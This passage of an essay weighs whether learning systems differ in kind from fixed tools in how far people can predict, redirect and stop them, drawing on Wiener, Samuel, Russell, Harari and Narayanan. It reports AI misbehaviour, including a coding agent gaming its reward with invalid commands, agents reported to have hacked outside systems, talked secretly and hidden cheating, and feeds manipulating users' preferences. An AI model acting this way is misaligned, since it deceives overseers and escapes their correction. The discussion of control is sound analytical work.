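# Do algorithms that adapt to outcomes differ in kind from fixed tools in how far their effects can be controlled?

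## Fixed rules, feedback devices and systems that learn

Most machines follow a rule that stays the same however their actions turn out. Others change what they do according to a score, such as the clicks a news feed attracts or the profit a pricing program brings in. Whether this difference is one of kind or only of degree matters for controlling the machines' effects on users and society. Product testers assume that a device will keep behaving as it did in the laboratory, and when something goes wrong, people usually hold the designer responsible because the designer decided how the device would behave. Both practices are harder to apply to a system that changes its own rule after release.

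Writers disagree about how much follows from this. Some hold that learning machines escape their makers' control, others that they remain tools, however elaborate, and others that the distinction depends on how one describes the system. Here, a *fixed tool* is a device whose rule linking inputs to outputs does not change with the results of its use, and an *adaptive system* is one that changes its own rule of behaviour in response to the results of its actions.

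### Four cases

A hammer is the plainest fixed tool. It senses nothing, and the person holding it supplies all the steering.

A thermostat uses feedback but does not learn, so it is still a fixed tool. When the room falls below the set temperature, the thermostat switches the heating on, and once the room has warmed, it switches the heating off. This is feedback because the thermostat responds to a temperature that its own signals have helped change. The rule it follows never changes. If the boiler breaks, the thermostat keeps sending the same signal, because nothing in the device detects that the signal has stopped working.

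A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots, is harder to classify. Its behaviour depends on a vast set of numbers called parameters or weights. Today, developers usually adjust these in training and then hold them constant while people use the model, according to *SoftModel* (2026), a paper on models that go on learning in service. Praising a chatbot's answer does not change the model, as Transformer's explainer for general readers, *Teaching AI to learn*, points out. A model in this state is called a *frozen model*, and by the definition above it is a fixed tool for as long as it stays frozen. Unlike the thermostat's rule, which an engineer wrote and can state, the model's rule came from a long series of adjustments guided by a score, and nobody can state it.

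Frozen models also vary their answers with the conversation so far, which can look like learning. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, keep the two apart. They credit the thermostat with no adaptation at all. An LLM, on their account, has contextual adaptation: it makes use of what is in front of it without changing its parameters. Some robotic grippers have parametric adaptation, since successes and failures change the parameters of their grasping rule. (Their purpose is to rank systems by agency, a notion with several rival definitions, and they treat it as a spectrum.)

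A system can still adapt when the model inside it is frozen, however. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) gave agents built on frozen models an external memory and set them 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank, four times each. After each attempt, the agent wrote itself a short rule for next time. When agents learned only whether they had succeeded, one model's success rate rose to 1.6 times that of the same agent without memory. When they also received the correct solution after failed attempts, it rose to 2.6 times. The model's parameters never changed, so whether the system counts as fixed depends on whether one means the model alone or the model together with its memory.

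Finally, some systems have parameters that change in use. The Tab model in Cursor, a program for writing code, suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. The company uses records of which suggestions people accept to train the next version. According to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025), releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took one and a half to two hours, while most other providers of language models released a new model every few months.

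### The learning loop

A system's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the policy as π(s, a), the probability of taking action *a* in situation *s*, and describes a learning system as one that adjusts its policy from experience to try to collect more reward. The *reward signal* is a number, and changes to the policy are kept if they increase it. This number may or may not track what the system's makers hoped for.

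A learning system repeatedly tries an action, receives a score for the result, and is updated to make high-scoring actions more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Jain gives a simplified version of the reward for Tab. Suppose the makers want a suggestion to appear only when the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. They set the reward at 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing the suggestion earns an average of 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25. This is positive exactly when *p* is above 25%, so updates that raise the average reward push the policy toward showing suggestions above that threshold and withholding those below it. The makers don't have to write rules for recognising when a suggestion would be a nuisance. The version trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions, and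 its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

Designers make the system try alternatives at random now and then, because if it only repeated its best action so far, it would never produce evidence that another had become better. No instrument measures whether a post was worth reading, so designers have the system track a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of what they want. Ziv Epstein, first author of a study of 715 users of X (formerly Twitter), says in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that platforms rely on engagement because it is easy to measure. His team found that X's feed was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's stated values than posts that matched them.

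### What control means

People use "control" to mean several abilities, including predicting a system's effects, redirecting it to do something else, and stopping or correcting it before much harm has occurred. It is possible to have one of these abilities without another. A driver whose brakes fail on a hill can foresee the crash, and may still be able to steer, but cannot stop. A casino can stop its roulette wheel at any time but cannot predict which number will come up.

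Freezing a model mostly serves prediction. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, says in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that static weights are what trust in today's AI relies on, since what worked yesterday should work today, whereas a model that kept learning could behave differently for different users. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, add a point about paperwork. Test reports, safety reviews and outside certificates all refer to one exact file, and any ordinary update produces a different file. Their remedy exploits rounding. A compressed model stores each parameter as a coarse, rounded value, and they let learning move the parameter only within the interval that rounds back to the same stored value. An operator can then subtract the update and have the certified model back, bit for bit. Liu and colleagues are careful to say that the old test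 results do not carry over to the updated model. So their method makes a change to the model fully correctable and does little for prediction. (Nor does subtraction undo anything that the updated model has already done to somebody.)

Developers can sometimes correct behaviour they failed to predict by changing how it is scored. Cursor also trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' responses, and *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes two strategies the company had not foreseen. Composer works partly by issuing commands, for instance to read a file. Cursor at first discarded any training example that contained an invalid command, so Composer learned to avoid penalties by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalise it for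 code it had not written, and the rate of editing fell. Cursor responded to the first strategy by counting invalid commands as failures, and to the second by changing the reward function. This is the company's own account, and it can include only the strategies that somebody noticed.

Once these abilities are separated, a difference in kind means that some method of control that works on fixed tools fails altogether on adaptive ones. If the method still works but takes more work or guarantees less, the difference is one of degree. For example, one round of tests before release describes a fixed tool for as long as it lasts, apart from wear and tear, but an adaptive system may change its rule within a day and need testing again. Testing can still work in that case, as Cursor shows by running a set of tests on each new version of Composer before releasing it, as often as every five hours. It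 would fail altogether only for a system that changed with no pause for testing, and even then one could try to test the learning procedure instead of the policy it had reached that day. The answer may also depend on the ability in question. Adaptive systems might differ in kind from fixed tools in how well people can predict their effects, but only in degree in how well people can redirect them.

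Fixed tools can also be unpredictable. A frozen LLM, for example, can respond to an untested request in a way its developers did not expect. Comparing learning systems only with simple tools such as hammers is therefore unfair, because some of the large difference between them comes from complexity and would exist without any learning during use.

### A feed with two kinds of post

A strategy can arise that nobody chose. For example, a feed might have calm posts, which users click 5% of the time, and angry posts, which they click 8% of the time. The example holds these rates constant, though real users' tastes can change with what they see. A fixed rule that shows equal numbers of each gets clicks on 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 8% = 6.5% of posts.

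A learner in its place keeps a running average of clicks for each kind of post, shows the kind with the higher average nine times out of ten, and picks at random the rest of the time. Once the averages settle, angry posts have the higher one, so they fill that 90% of the feed and half of the random tenth. The feed is then 95% angry posts, and its click rate is 0.95 × 8% + 0.05 × 5% = 7.85%. The makers wrote a procedure for changing the rule, with no line about anger, and the users' clicks led it to favour angry posts.

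Anyone who knew the two click rates could have predicted this with simple arithmetic. The makers generally don't know the rates, which is why they wanted a system that learns.

Suppose next that 2% of angry posts draw a complaint, and the makers change the score to subtract three clicks for each complaint. An angry post now scores 8% − 3 × 2% = 2% on average, against 5% for a calm one, so the learner shifts to calm posts.

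| Per 100 posts shown | Angry posts | Clicks | Complaints | Score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, half of each | 50 | 6.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| Learner scored on clicks alone | 95 | 7.85 | 1.9 | 2.15 |
| Learner scored with the penalty | 5 | 5.15 | 0.1 | 4.85 |

The makers never chose the angry feed, but they could redirect it without editing the policy directly or even knowing that anger was what drew the complaints. In this respect the learning system is easier to steer than the fixed rule, which would have kept showing half of each until somebody rewrote it.

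Steering it takes some care, however, because the penalty has no effect on the choice unless it exceeds 1.5 clicks per complaint. At one click per complaint, angry posts still score 6% and the feed doesn't change. The penalty also reduces only the harms that people complain about. If 0.5% of angry posts drew complaints instead of 2%, they would score 6.5% even at three clicks per complaint, and the feed would still choose them. The makers also lose clicks, which fall from 7.85 to 5.15 per hundred posts, fewer than under the fixed rule.

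The correction also takes effect with a delay. Suppose the learner weighs all its history equally and has already shown *N* angry posts, averaging 8%, when the new score comes in. After *M* more angry posts at 2%, its running average is (8*N* + 2*M*)/(*N* + *M*), which drops below 5% only when *M* is greater than *N*. The learner therefore has to show more angry posts after the correction than it showed before. Designers can shorten the delay by discarding old data, but they have to recognize the need to do so.

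Real feeds have a similar division of labour. X's system predicts how likely a given user is to like a post, reply to it, report it and so on, multiplies each probability by a weight, and adds up the results. The predictions are forecasts, as Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, put it, while the weights are a judgment that the platform makes. The weights X published in August 2026 include 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report, according to Social Media Today. (A report does not cancel 468 likes, since the weights apply to predicted probabilities, and reports are rare.)

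Changing such weights does not always help. Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 version of X's system in a simulation and found that changing the weights did little to reduce the advantage of posts from unreliable sources, and sometimes increased it. They got better results with a score that held a post back until the system predicted enough replies and quotations, which take more thought than a like. Platforms can also be slow to change the weights. Facebook began in 2017 to count an "angry" reaction as worth five likes, according to The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*. The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* recounts that Facebook cut the figure to four in 2018, and that its data scientists had established by 2019 that posts drawing that reaction were more likely to contain misinformation. Facebook eventually cut the weight to zero,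 but by the Post's estimate it had spent three years amplifying some of the worst material on its platform.

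## The case that learning machines escape their makers' control

Nobody chose the angry feed in the last example, but the idea that a machine might arrive at its own strategy is much older than news feeds. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), lectured on it in Chicago in December 1959, and *Science* published a version the following May. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that learning machines differ in kind from fixed tools, and later writers have mostly extended his argument.

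### A program that beat its author

Wiener rejected the saying that nothing can come out of a machine which has not been put into it, and the comfort people often took from it that they could step in at any time and change what a machine was doing. He granted that people may, in principle, be able to understand any machine they build, but this might take them years, and the machine might finish its task long before then.

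Wiener's evidence came from a draughts (checkers) program that improved with play, written by Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM. A draughts program that doesn't learn scores each move by adding up a few quantities, such as pieces won, mobility and command of the board, each multiplied by a weight that the programmer has set. It then picks the move with the highest score. In a later book, *God and Golem, Inc*, Wiener gives sample weights of 10 for command, 3 for mobility and 2 for pieces, and an alternative set of 9, 4 and 4. Suppose one move gains a unit of command, while another gains a unit of mobility and captures two pieces. With the first set of weights, the moves score 10 and 3 + 2 × 2 = 7, so the program takes command of the board. With the second, they score 9 and 4 + 2 × 4 = 12, so it takes the pieces.

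A game-playing program that learns stops from time to time, reviews the record of past games, and calculates which weights would have best fitted the won games. It then uses those weights when it resumes play. The programmer still chooses which quantities the program weighs, but no longer decides how much each one counts.

Wiener ranked machines by how much they revise their own policies. The lowest kind follows a rigid policy. The next kind changes its policy based on past games. A still higher kind would also revise how it revises, for example by working out how much of the past is still relevant. A chess theorist does this when he decides that old games have little to teach because everyone now plays differently. In 1960, engineers had built very successful machines with rigid policies and were beginning to build ones whose policies improved. Wiener saw no level at which they would have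 to stop, though he expected the human brain to stay ahead at some level for a long time. By this ranking, Cursor's coding models belong with Samuel's program. The company's engineers still do the higher kind of revising themselves, as when they changed how they scored Composer.

After 10 to 20 hours of play, Wiener reported, learning draughts programs were markedly better than the people who had programmed them. He concluded that they escape their makers' "completely effective control". This is a more modest claim than it may sound, since Samuel could have switched the program off or rewritten it at any point in those 20 hours. He had lost only the ability to foresee its play well enough to beat it. (The philosopher Andreas Matthias later built an argument about moral responsibility on this kind of loss.)

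In *God and Golem*, Wiener considers the reply that the designer built all this unexpected skill into the machine. He accepts that this is true in one sense, but says Samuel would easily have beaten his draughts program if he had foreseen all its new habits. Samuel's defeat shows that he didn't foresee how the program would play, but it doesn't show that learning was the reason. A program whose rules never change can also beat its author by searching more moves ahead than he can. Samuel, who rejected Wiener's thesis in a published reply, was no expert at draughts, and by Wiener's account he could beat the program again after a little more instruction and practice.

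Wiener's remarks about opponents make a better argument. A trick that exploits a rigid player's weak point will always work, but it may stop working against a player that learns. People overseeing a machine face the same problem, because test results for an adaptive system go out of date.

In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the US Senate that an average player could use an unusual but legal style of play to beat Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player. The style will keep working against such a program as long as its developers leave it unchanged. This is useful for control because people can warn each other about a fault that doesn't change.

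### Strategy, speed and purpose

Wiener's paper contains three separate worries. A machine may find a strategy that nobody foresaw, it may act faster than people can understand it, and people may have given it the wrong purpose. He moves between them freely, but they depend on learning to different extents.

Even a machine that doesn't learn can act too fast for people to control. One of Wiener's examples is a car that hits a wall before the driver can react. His more interesting point is that people rely on feedback to act, so being able to stop a machine is of little use to someone who doesn't know it needs stopping. He compares this to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but don't signal where his limbs are, so he can't stand up.

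The bottle factory is his industrial version. Its owner programs it for maximum productivity, and unsold bottles bankrupt him before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier. If the factory makes 10,000 more bottles a day than it can sell, that delay leaves him with about 1.8 million unsold bottles. Nothing in the factory learns. The owner could have predicted its exact output and shut it down at any time, but he didn't know the bottles weren't selling.

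Learning makes the problem of speed worse in one respect, but this looks like a difference of degree. If a team needs a week to work out how a policy behaves and the system updates it every day, the team's findings will describe a policy seven versions old. Wiener observes that trouble arises whenever two controllers work on very different time scales, whichever is faster, and here the makers can narrow the gap by having the system update less often.

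A wrong purpose can also ruin the owner of a fixed machine, as the bottle factory shows. Wiener's favourite illustration was "The Monkey's Paw", a story by W. W. Jacobs in which a couple wish on a talisman for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death in a factory. Wiener expected automation, especially automation that learns, to carry out instructions just as literally, regardless of what people meant. If people train a machine to win a war game and their definition of victory leaves out their own side's survival, the machine may win at the cost of everyone it was supposed to protect.

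He doesn't explain why learning should make this worse, but there is a plausible reason. A fixed rule pursues a badly stated purpose only in the way somebody wrote down, so a careful reader might foresee the problem. A learning system tries many things and keeps whatever scores well, so it is more likely to find actions that score well but that its makers don't want. Composer's invalid commands are an example, since no engineer would have written a rule calling for them.

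The three worries are most serious in combination. People rarely state their purposes in full, and usually they don't need to, because they can start something, watch how it goes and adjust. In *God and Golem*, Wiener says that in such cases the feedback "goes through us". He adds that he would hate to ride in the first trial of a car steered by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle he could use to take over. People can't read a learning machine's strategy in advance, and if the machine is also fast, they can't watch and adjust. They then have to rely entirely on having specified the right goal at the start, which is why Wiener said they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

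Safety devices give only limited protection. Engineers can design a pump to empty itself instead of exploding if it fails. Wiener thought such devices legitimate and useful against a danger that people already understand, but of very little value against one that nobody has recognized. A strategy that the machine has only just learned may well be an unrecognized danger.

This is a strong argument, but it works only if all its conditions hold at once, and none of Wiener's working examples met them all. The draughts program's strategy was unforeseen, but its purpose was clear and losing a game did no harm. The bottle factory behaved entirely predictably, although it had the wrong purpose. A learning machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons would meet every condition, but this example was hypothetical. Wiener pointed out that its makers would have to train it on war games, because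 enough real nuclear war to train it would probably wipe out humanity first.

Norbert Wiener did not think escape was inevitable. In "Machines Smarter Than Men?", a 1964 interview with *U.S. News & World Report*, he said people could keep the machine under control if they treated it as a way to extend their own powers. He worried more about people who wanted to leave everything to it.

### Feeds that change their users

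Russell's best-known example is social media algorithms, which billions of people use. In a passage from *Human Compatible* (2019) that Murray reproduces in *Algorithms That Change Us*, he argues that for an algorithm meant to get the most clicks, "the solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to show people what they like. The algorithms "aren't particularly intelligent", he says, but they can affect the whole world because they reach so many people.

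A feed could gain clicks by changing a user's tastes, as an invented example shows. Suppose a user wants football on some days and politics on others, and the feed can't predict which, so it picks the right topic half the time. She clicks 10% of posts on the topic she wants that day and 2% of the others, so the feed averages 6 clicks per 100 posts. If she came to care only about politics, the feed could show her politics every day and average 10. Changing her tastes might take 100 posts that draw only 4 clicks, 2 fewer than usual, but the feed would recover those 2 clicks over the next 50 posts.

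If the makers score such a system on its clicks over several months, updates that raise the score could therefore push it toward changing the user. But if they credit each post only with its own click, as in the feed with calm and angry posts, changing the user earns no credit, because the extra clicks come later and on other posts. The feed might still change people's tastes, but only by accident. So Russell's argument depends on how long a period the score covers and on whether real systems find the strategy of changing users, which experiments would need to test.

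In his Senate testimony, he goes further and says that theoretical analysis and simulations suggest recommender systems maximize engagement by manipulating users over a long period rather than by learning to provide suitable content. He supports this with a 2022 paper he wrote with Micah Carroll and others. He also expects polarization, because he considers it common sense that people with more extreme views are more predictable. He adds that nobody can run large-scale experiments to test the hypothesis because the companies are too secretive. Later in the testimony, he says without qualification that these systems "learn to manipulate humans and polarize societies", but his evidence supports his earlier, more cautious claim.

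If Russell is right, the makers of a feed have lost some ability to predict its effects, since they wanted clicks and the feed changed its users. They can still redirect it by changing its objective. Russell treats feeds as an early example of the King Midas problem, in which a machine pursues a fixed objective that people have specified badly. He also remarks that very large corporations protect these simple algorithms, so the people who can't redirect them are mostly outsiders.

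Users may have even less control over a learning feed than its makers do. They normally correct a feed by ignoring what they don't want, which works only while the feed isn't shaping their wants. Once it has changed what a user wants, she stops objecting, and neither she nor the company receives any sign that something went wrong. Advertisers and newspapers with fixed habits can also change people's tastes, but a learning feed could detect which changes raise its score and produce more of them without anyone intending it.

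Russell does fear that people will lose the ability to stop a machine, but he connects that fear with more capable systems, which might prevent human interference or deceive people to achieve an objective. He asked the Senate to require every provider to have a proven way of shutting down a system and all its copies. ERR's *TI pioneer*, an interview for Estonia's public broadcaster, reports his view that such a mechanism is hard to build but essential. He says nobody can simply unplug a capable AI system, so he wants a cryptographic shutdown code that the system can't crack, disable or erase by copying itself. In 2026 he argued in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy* that developers should have to show that a system is safe before they release it, as aircraft makers do. Developers can meet that requirement more easily if the model doesn't keep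 learning after release.

Russell's own history of the field complicates the idea that learning makes machines unpredictable. He told the Senate that for most of that history, AI systems were largely predictable, and engineers could usually tell in advance whether a design change would improve them. He dates the loss of predictability to the last decade, when developers turned to deep learning, which trains networks with billions of adjustable parameters whose workings nobody understands. But Samuel showed his learning program on television in 1956. If machines could learn for half a century and remain mostly predictable, then the size and obscurity of the new networks caused much of the unpredictability, and a network is just as obscure after its developers stop training it.

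### Agents, appliances and tools

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI differs in kind from earlier inventions. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview about his book *Nexus* (2024), he says that AI "is not a tool. It's an agent." People who invent a printing press decide what to print, and people who invent an atom bomb decide which cities to bomb, but he says AI starts to make such decisions itself and will eventually decide which new AIs to develop. In The Wall Street Journal's *'Sapiens' Author Yuval Noah Harari on the Promise and Peril of AI* (2025), he explained that by "agent" he means that AI "can make decisions independently of us". At Davos in January 2026, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he said that AI "can learn and change by itself and make decisions by itself", and compared it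 to a knife that can decide whether to cut salad or commit murder.

Harari's examples, though, mostly concern making decisions, which is different from learning. He mentions bank AIs that decide who gets a loan. But a fixed formula that awards points for income and years in a job could also settle each application without anyone at the bank considering it. If that counts as a decision, then a thermostat decides when to heat the room. If a decision requires something more, Harari needs to say what it is. His contrast with the printing press is real, because a person chooses every page that a press prints, while the bank's staff choose only the formula. But since the formula is itself a fixed tool, this contrast doesn't separate fixed tools from systems that learn.

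Harari worries mainly that people will lose the ability to redirect AI, which he compares to a knife whose holder no longer chooses what it cuts. He also fears that people will be unable to correct AI's mistakes, especially in dictatorships, which have no free courts or press to catch them. He says a dictator who adopts AI takes on a subordinate he has no chance of controlling.

But his advice at Davos assumed that people have a good deal of control. He asked political leaders to decide now whether their countries will recognize AIs as legal persons, able to own property and bring lawsuits, because in ten years others will have decided for them. He was warning about powers that people might give away, which a government could grant to a frozen model as easily as to one that keeps learning.

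Philosophy Now's review *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari* points out that one of the book's guiding metaphors is Goethe's poem about the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and can't make it stop. Wiener used the same fable in 1960. The broom learns nothing, so it is an odd choice of metaphor for Harari, who thinks that AI is unlike every earlier tool. It carries water exactly as the apprentice told it to, and he can see what will happen next but lacks the spell to stop it.

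Jon Dron, who studies learning and technology at Athabasca University in Canada, defines a tool more carefully. In *Just a metatool?*, he proposes that a tool is an object that someone uses for a purpose, that extends what they can do, and with which they carry out some organized action that changes something other than the tool. By this definition a dish sponge is a tool because the person washing up organizes its work, while a dishwasher is what Dron calls an appliance, since its maker has already organized the washing. He is also reluctant to call a sheepdog a tool. The shepherd's tools are the commands and treats used to direct the dog.

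Dron thinks that generative AI, the kind that produces text or images on request, resembles the sheepdog. The user's tools are the prompts, and the AI does the work on its own. No person designed this work or can inspect it, unlike a dishwasher's washing. Unlike a sheepdog, the AI uses tools itself, such as web crawlers and programming languages, so Dron suggests the name "metatool". He offers all this tentatively. He denies that such systems have intentions of their own and thinks they act on those of their users.

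Dron's classification doesn't depend on whether the system learns while people are using it. For him, a frozen chatbot is a metatool, and a dishwasher is not a tool at all, though it is a fixed tool in the sense used here. He is asking who organizes the work, and his main worry is about prediction. He says people who call generative AI a tool overestimate their own part in what it produces and expect its results to be more predictable than they are. He doesn't suggest that they can't stop it.

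He does describe a loss of the ability to redirect, but another company causes it, not the machine. He says Amazon's search could match a shopper's needs exactly but instead pushes things Amazon would like her to buy, which suggests that the search is Amazon's tool rather than hers.

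## The case that learning machines are still tools

Arthur Samuel, who wrote the draughts program that Wiener used as evidence, thought Wiener had drawn the wrong lesson from it. He replied in *Science* in September 1960. In the passages quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, Samuel says that a machine has no will and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argues that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones derived from those by rules the programmer specified.

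Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981) was no milder in comments on one of Wiener's early papers, where he described Wiener's later fear of automation as almost paranoid and accused Wiener's followers of "flaying the computer for man's failings". He preferred Wiener's 1952 view that the machine's dangers were only those of our own stupidity in material form.

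### What follows from a rule

Samuel's idea of a subsidiary intention describes learning rather well. The makers of the feed with calm and angry posts intended to get clicks, and the learning procedure derived "show angry posts" from that intention without needing magic or a will.

It is less clear that the programmer put everything in. The weights in Samuel's learning draughts program depended on the procedure he wrote and on the games it had played, in which other people chose half the moves. But the program also played against itself, as American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* recounts. No outside opponent contributed to those games, and Samuel still could not tell in advance how well the program would play.

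A result can follow strictly from a rule without the rule's author being able to foresee it. For example, one rule halves a whole number if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and then repeats with the result. Starting from 26, this reaches 1 in 10 steps, but starting from 27, it takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232. The rule is simple, but the practical way to find out what happens to 27 is to work through the steps. So a program's behavior can derive from the programmer's intentions without the programmer having predicted it, even when the program's rule never changes.

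A learning machine's behavior derives from a score that people set, so people can redirect the machine by changing the score, as the makers of the feed did. If Samuel had rewarded his program for losing, the same procedure would have looked for weights that lose. This is the sound part of Samuel's case, though it only helps people who notice the problem in time and have access to the score.

He also claimed that anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion. Wiener's argument depends on neither belief, because people can lose control of things that have no will, such as forest fires.

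### The companies behind the machine

Rehak (2025), a more recent defender of the tool view, argues in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* that talking as though machines had wills diverts attention from the companies and public authorities that program, buy and deploy AI for their own purposes. Rehak holds that agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation and a conscious decision that could have gone otherwise, whereas AI systems get their goals from outside. On this view, even the variation in a chatbot's answers comes from random parameters that its developers chose to include. When a system fails to serve its purpose, the manufacturer or operator adjusts it, as people do with tools.

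The philosopher Deborah Johnson argued in 2006 that computer systems are moral entities but not moral agents, since their aims come from the people who design and use them. In 2010 the computer scientist Joanna Bryson addressed learning directly, writing that people determine a robot's goals and behaviour by specifying either its intelligence or how it acquires that intelligence.

Rehak makes a related point about the word "autonomous", which engineers originally used for machines with some flexibility in how they reached a goal. With a conveyor belt, people fix both the goal and every step toward it, whereas an "autonomous" machine works out some of the steps while people still set the goal. Composer fits this description, since Cursor set the goal and Composer arrived at invalid commands as a means to it. But the problem lay in the means, so it is little comfort that Cursor chose the goal.

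Rehak's point about companies holds up better than his account of the machines. He says that today's systems entirely lack intention and internal representation. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, the agents communicated secretly on message boards, hacked into outside databases and covered up cheating. It is hard to see how a system could cover up cheating without representing something about its situation. *p(Doom) Is Stupid* nevertheless finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, and adds that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. That seems right, and it means that deciding whether the agents have agency would not settle how far their effects can be controlled.

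A company can choose a system's goals and own it outright, yet have only some kinds of control over it. Repairs show that somebody can redirect the system, but they come after the fault. *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026) reports that by late September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of agents doing things nobody had asked for, and OpenAI had paused training for the second time since July. OpenAI could evidently stop training, but it had not predicted the problems that would make it need to.

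Talk of machine agency may also weaken control in practice. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility is lost between an AI system and the office that uses it. They attribute these sinks to decisions about the design of the technology and the institution. A digital system keeps the records needed for accountability only if someone builds it to. Officials who believe that AI is inherently unaccountable may therefore buy a system without proper records and so make their belief true. Schmitz and Bryson want the staff who work with a system to be able to verify that it is functioning correctly.

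They admit that the word "tool" fits awkwardly. In their account, taken from the philosopher Martin Heidegger, a tool serves a particular purpose and gets its meaning from the person applying it to a problem. But governments increasingly buy general-purpose systems from a few global providers, which can go bankrupt or lose interest in the product. Somebody still controls the system in that case, but it may not be the office that depends on it.

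### Limits outside the machine

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor think that control comes largely from institutions. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". They argue that staying in control requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They count electricity as a normal technology too, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They expect AI to change society over decades, through decisions people and institutions make, and expect a growing share of people's jobs to consist of controlling AI.

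The argument relies on the steps between an invention and its effects. Somebody invents a method, somebody else may turn it into a product, and then people adopt the product and gradually change how they work. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate this with programming: language models are the invention, an AI code editor is the product, and individuals who make simple apps with it are early adopters. Benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, so people can intervene at many points. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that many limits on an AI system's power are, and should be, external to it, so the system cannot overcome them just by improving its own design.

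External limits suit adaptive systems because they don't depend on what the system has learned. Suppose a trading firm cuts off its program's access to the market once the program has lost $1 million. This works even if nobody understands the program's current strategy. But the cut-off has to be fast enough. If the program can lose $10,000 a second and the firm checks the losses only once a minute, the firm could lose nearly $600,000 beyond the limit before the next check.

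Learning during use also shortens the distance that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, since a product such as Cursor's Tab can change within hours. A regulator or customer who approved the product at launch would have approved only the first of many versions. They could still set limits for every version, but would have to do so without knowing what later versions will do.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that nobody can work out the social effects of powerful technologies from the technology alone. The spread of AI companions took most observers by surprise, they write, while the widely expected use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialized. They want governments to invest in resilience, the ability to adapt to unforeseen harms, instead of trying to prevent every harm in advance. Their case amounts to giving up a good deal of prediction and relying on the ability to redirect and correct.

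They still aim to predict how individual systems will behave, though. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper they co-wrote on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves. The paper proposes that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind accuracy. Two agents might each complete 80 of 100 tasks, but one fails on the same 20 every time and the other fails on a different 20 each time. An employer can keep the first agent away from the tasks it fails, but somebody has to check all of the second agent's work.

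In a lecture at Gresham College, Jones (2026) makes a similar division between systems that people can specify fully and open-ended ones such as language models. An open-ended system has no single correct answer to test against, so testing is not enough. People also have to contain it by filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring its behaviour and keeping humans involved in decisions. A chatbot that no longer learns needs these controls as much as one that does.

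*ai is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's argument from slow adoption. It accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but says it does not follow that AI is continuous with past technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves acknowledge a limit to the argument. In AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they reply to the writer Derek Thompson, who thinks that capabilities unknown even to AI's developers justify extraordinary restrictions. They still prefer resilience to such restrictions, but they point out that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organizations to adopt anything, so slow adoption protects computer networks less than it protects jobs.

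The Hugging Face break-in is a harder case for the tool view, because agents that hack into outside systems can get past an external limit without improving their own design. One could blame the people who built the limit, and Breakthrough Journal observes that those who play down such incidents tend to blame poor programming or bad security. That reply is consistent with the tool view, but it makes control depend on engineering that a leading AI company had not got right. Ordinary improvements may be enough, but the incident makes it less obvious that people can keep control without technical breakthroughs.

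The authors have also become somewhat more cautious about systems that improve themselves. In 2025 they said their account would hold even if AI could improve itself. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says it holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He still denies that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

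### Machines that only advise

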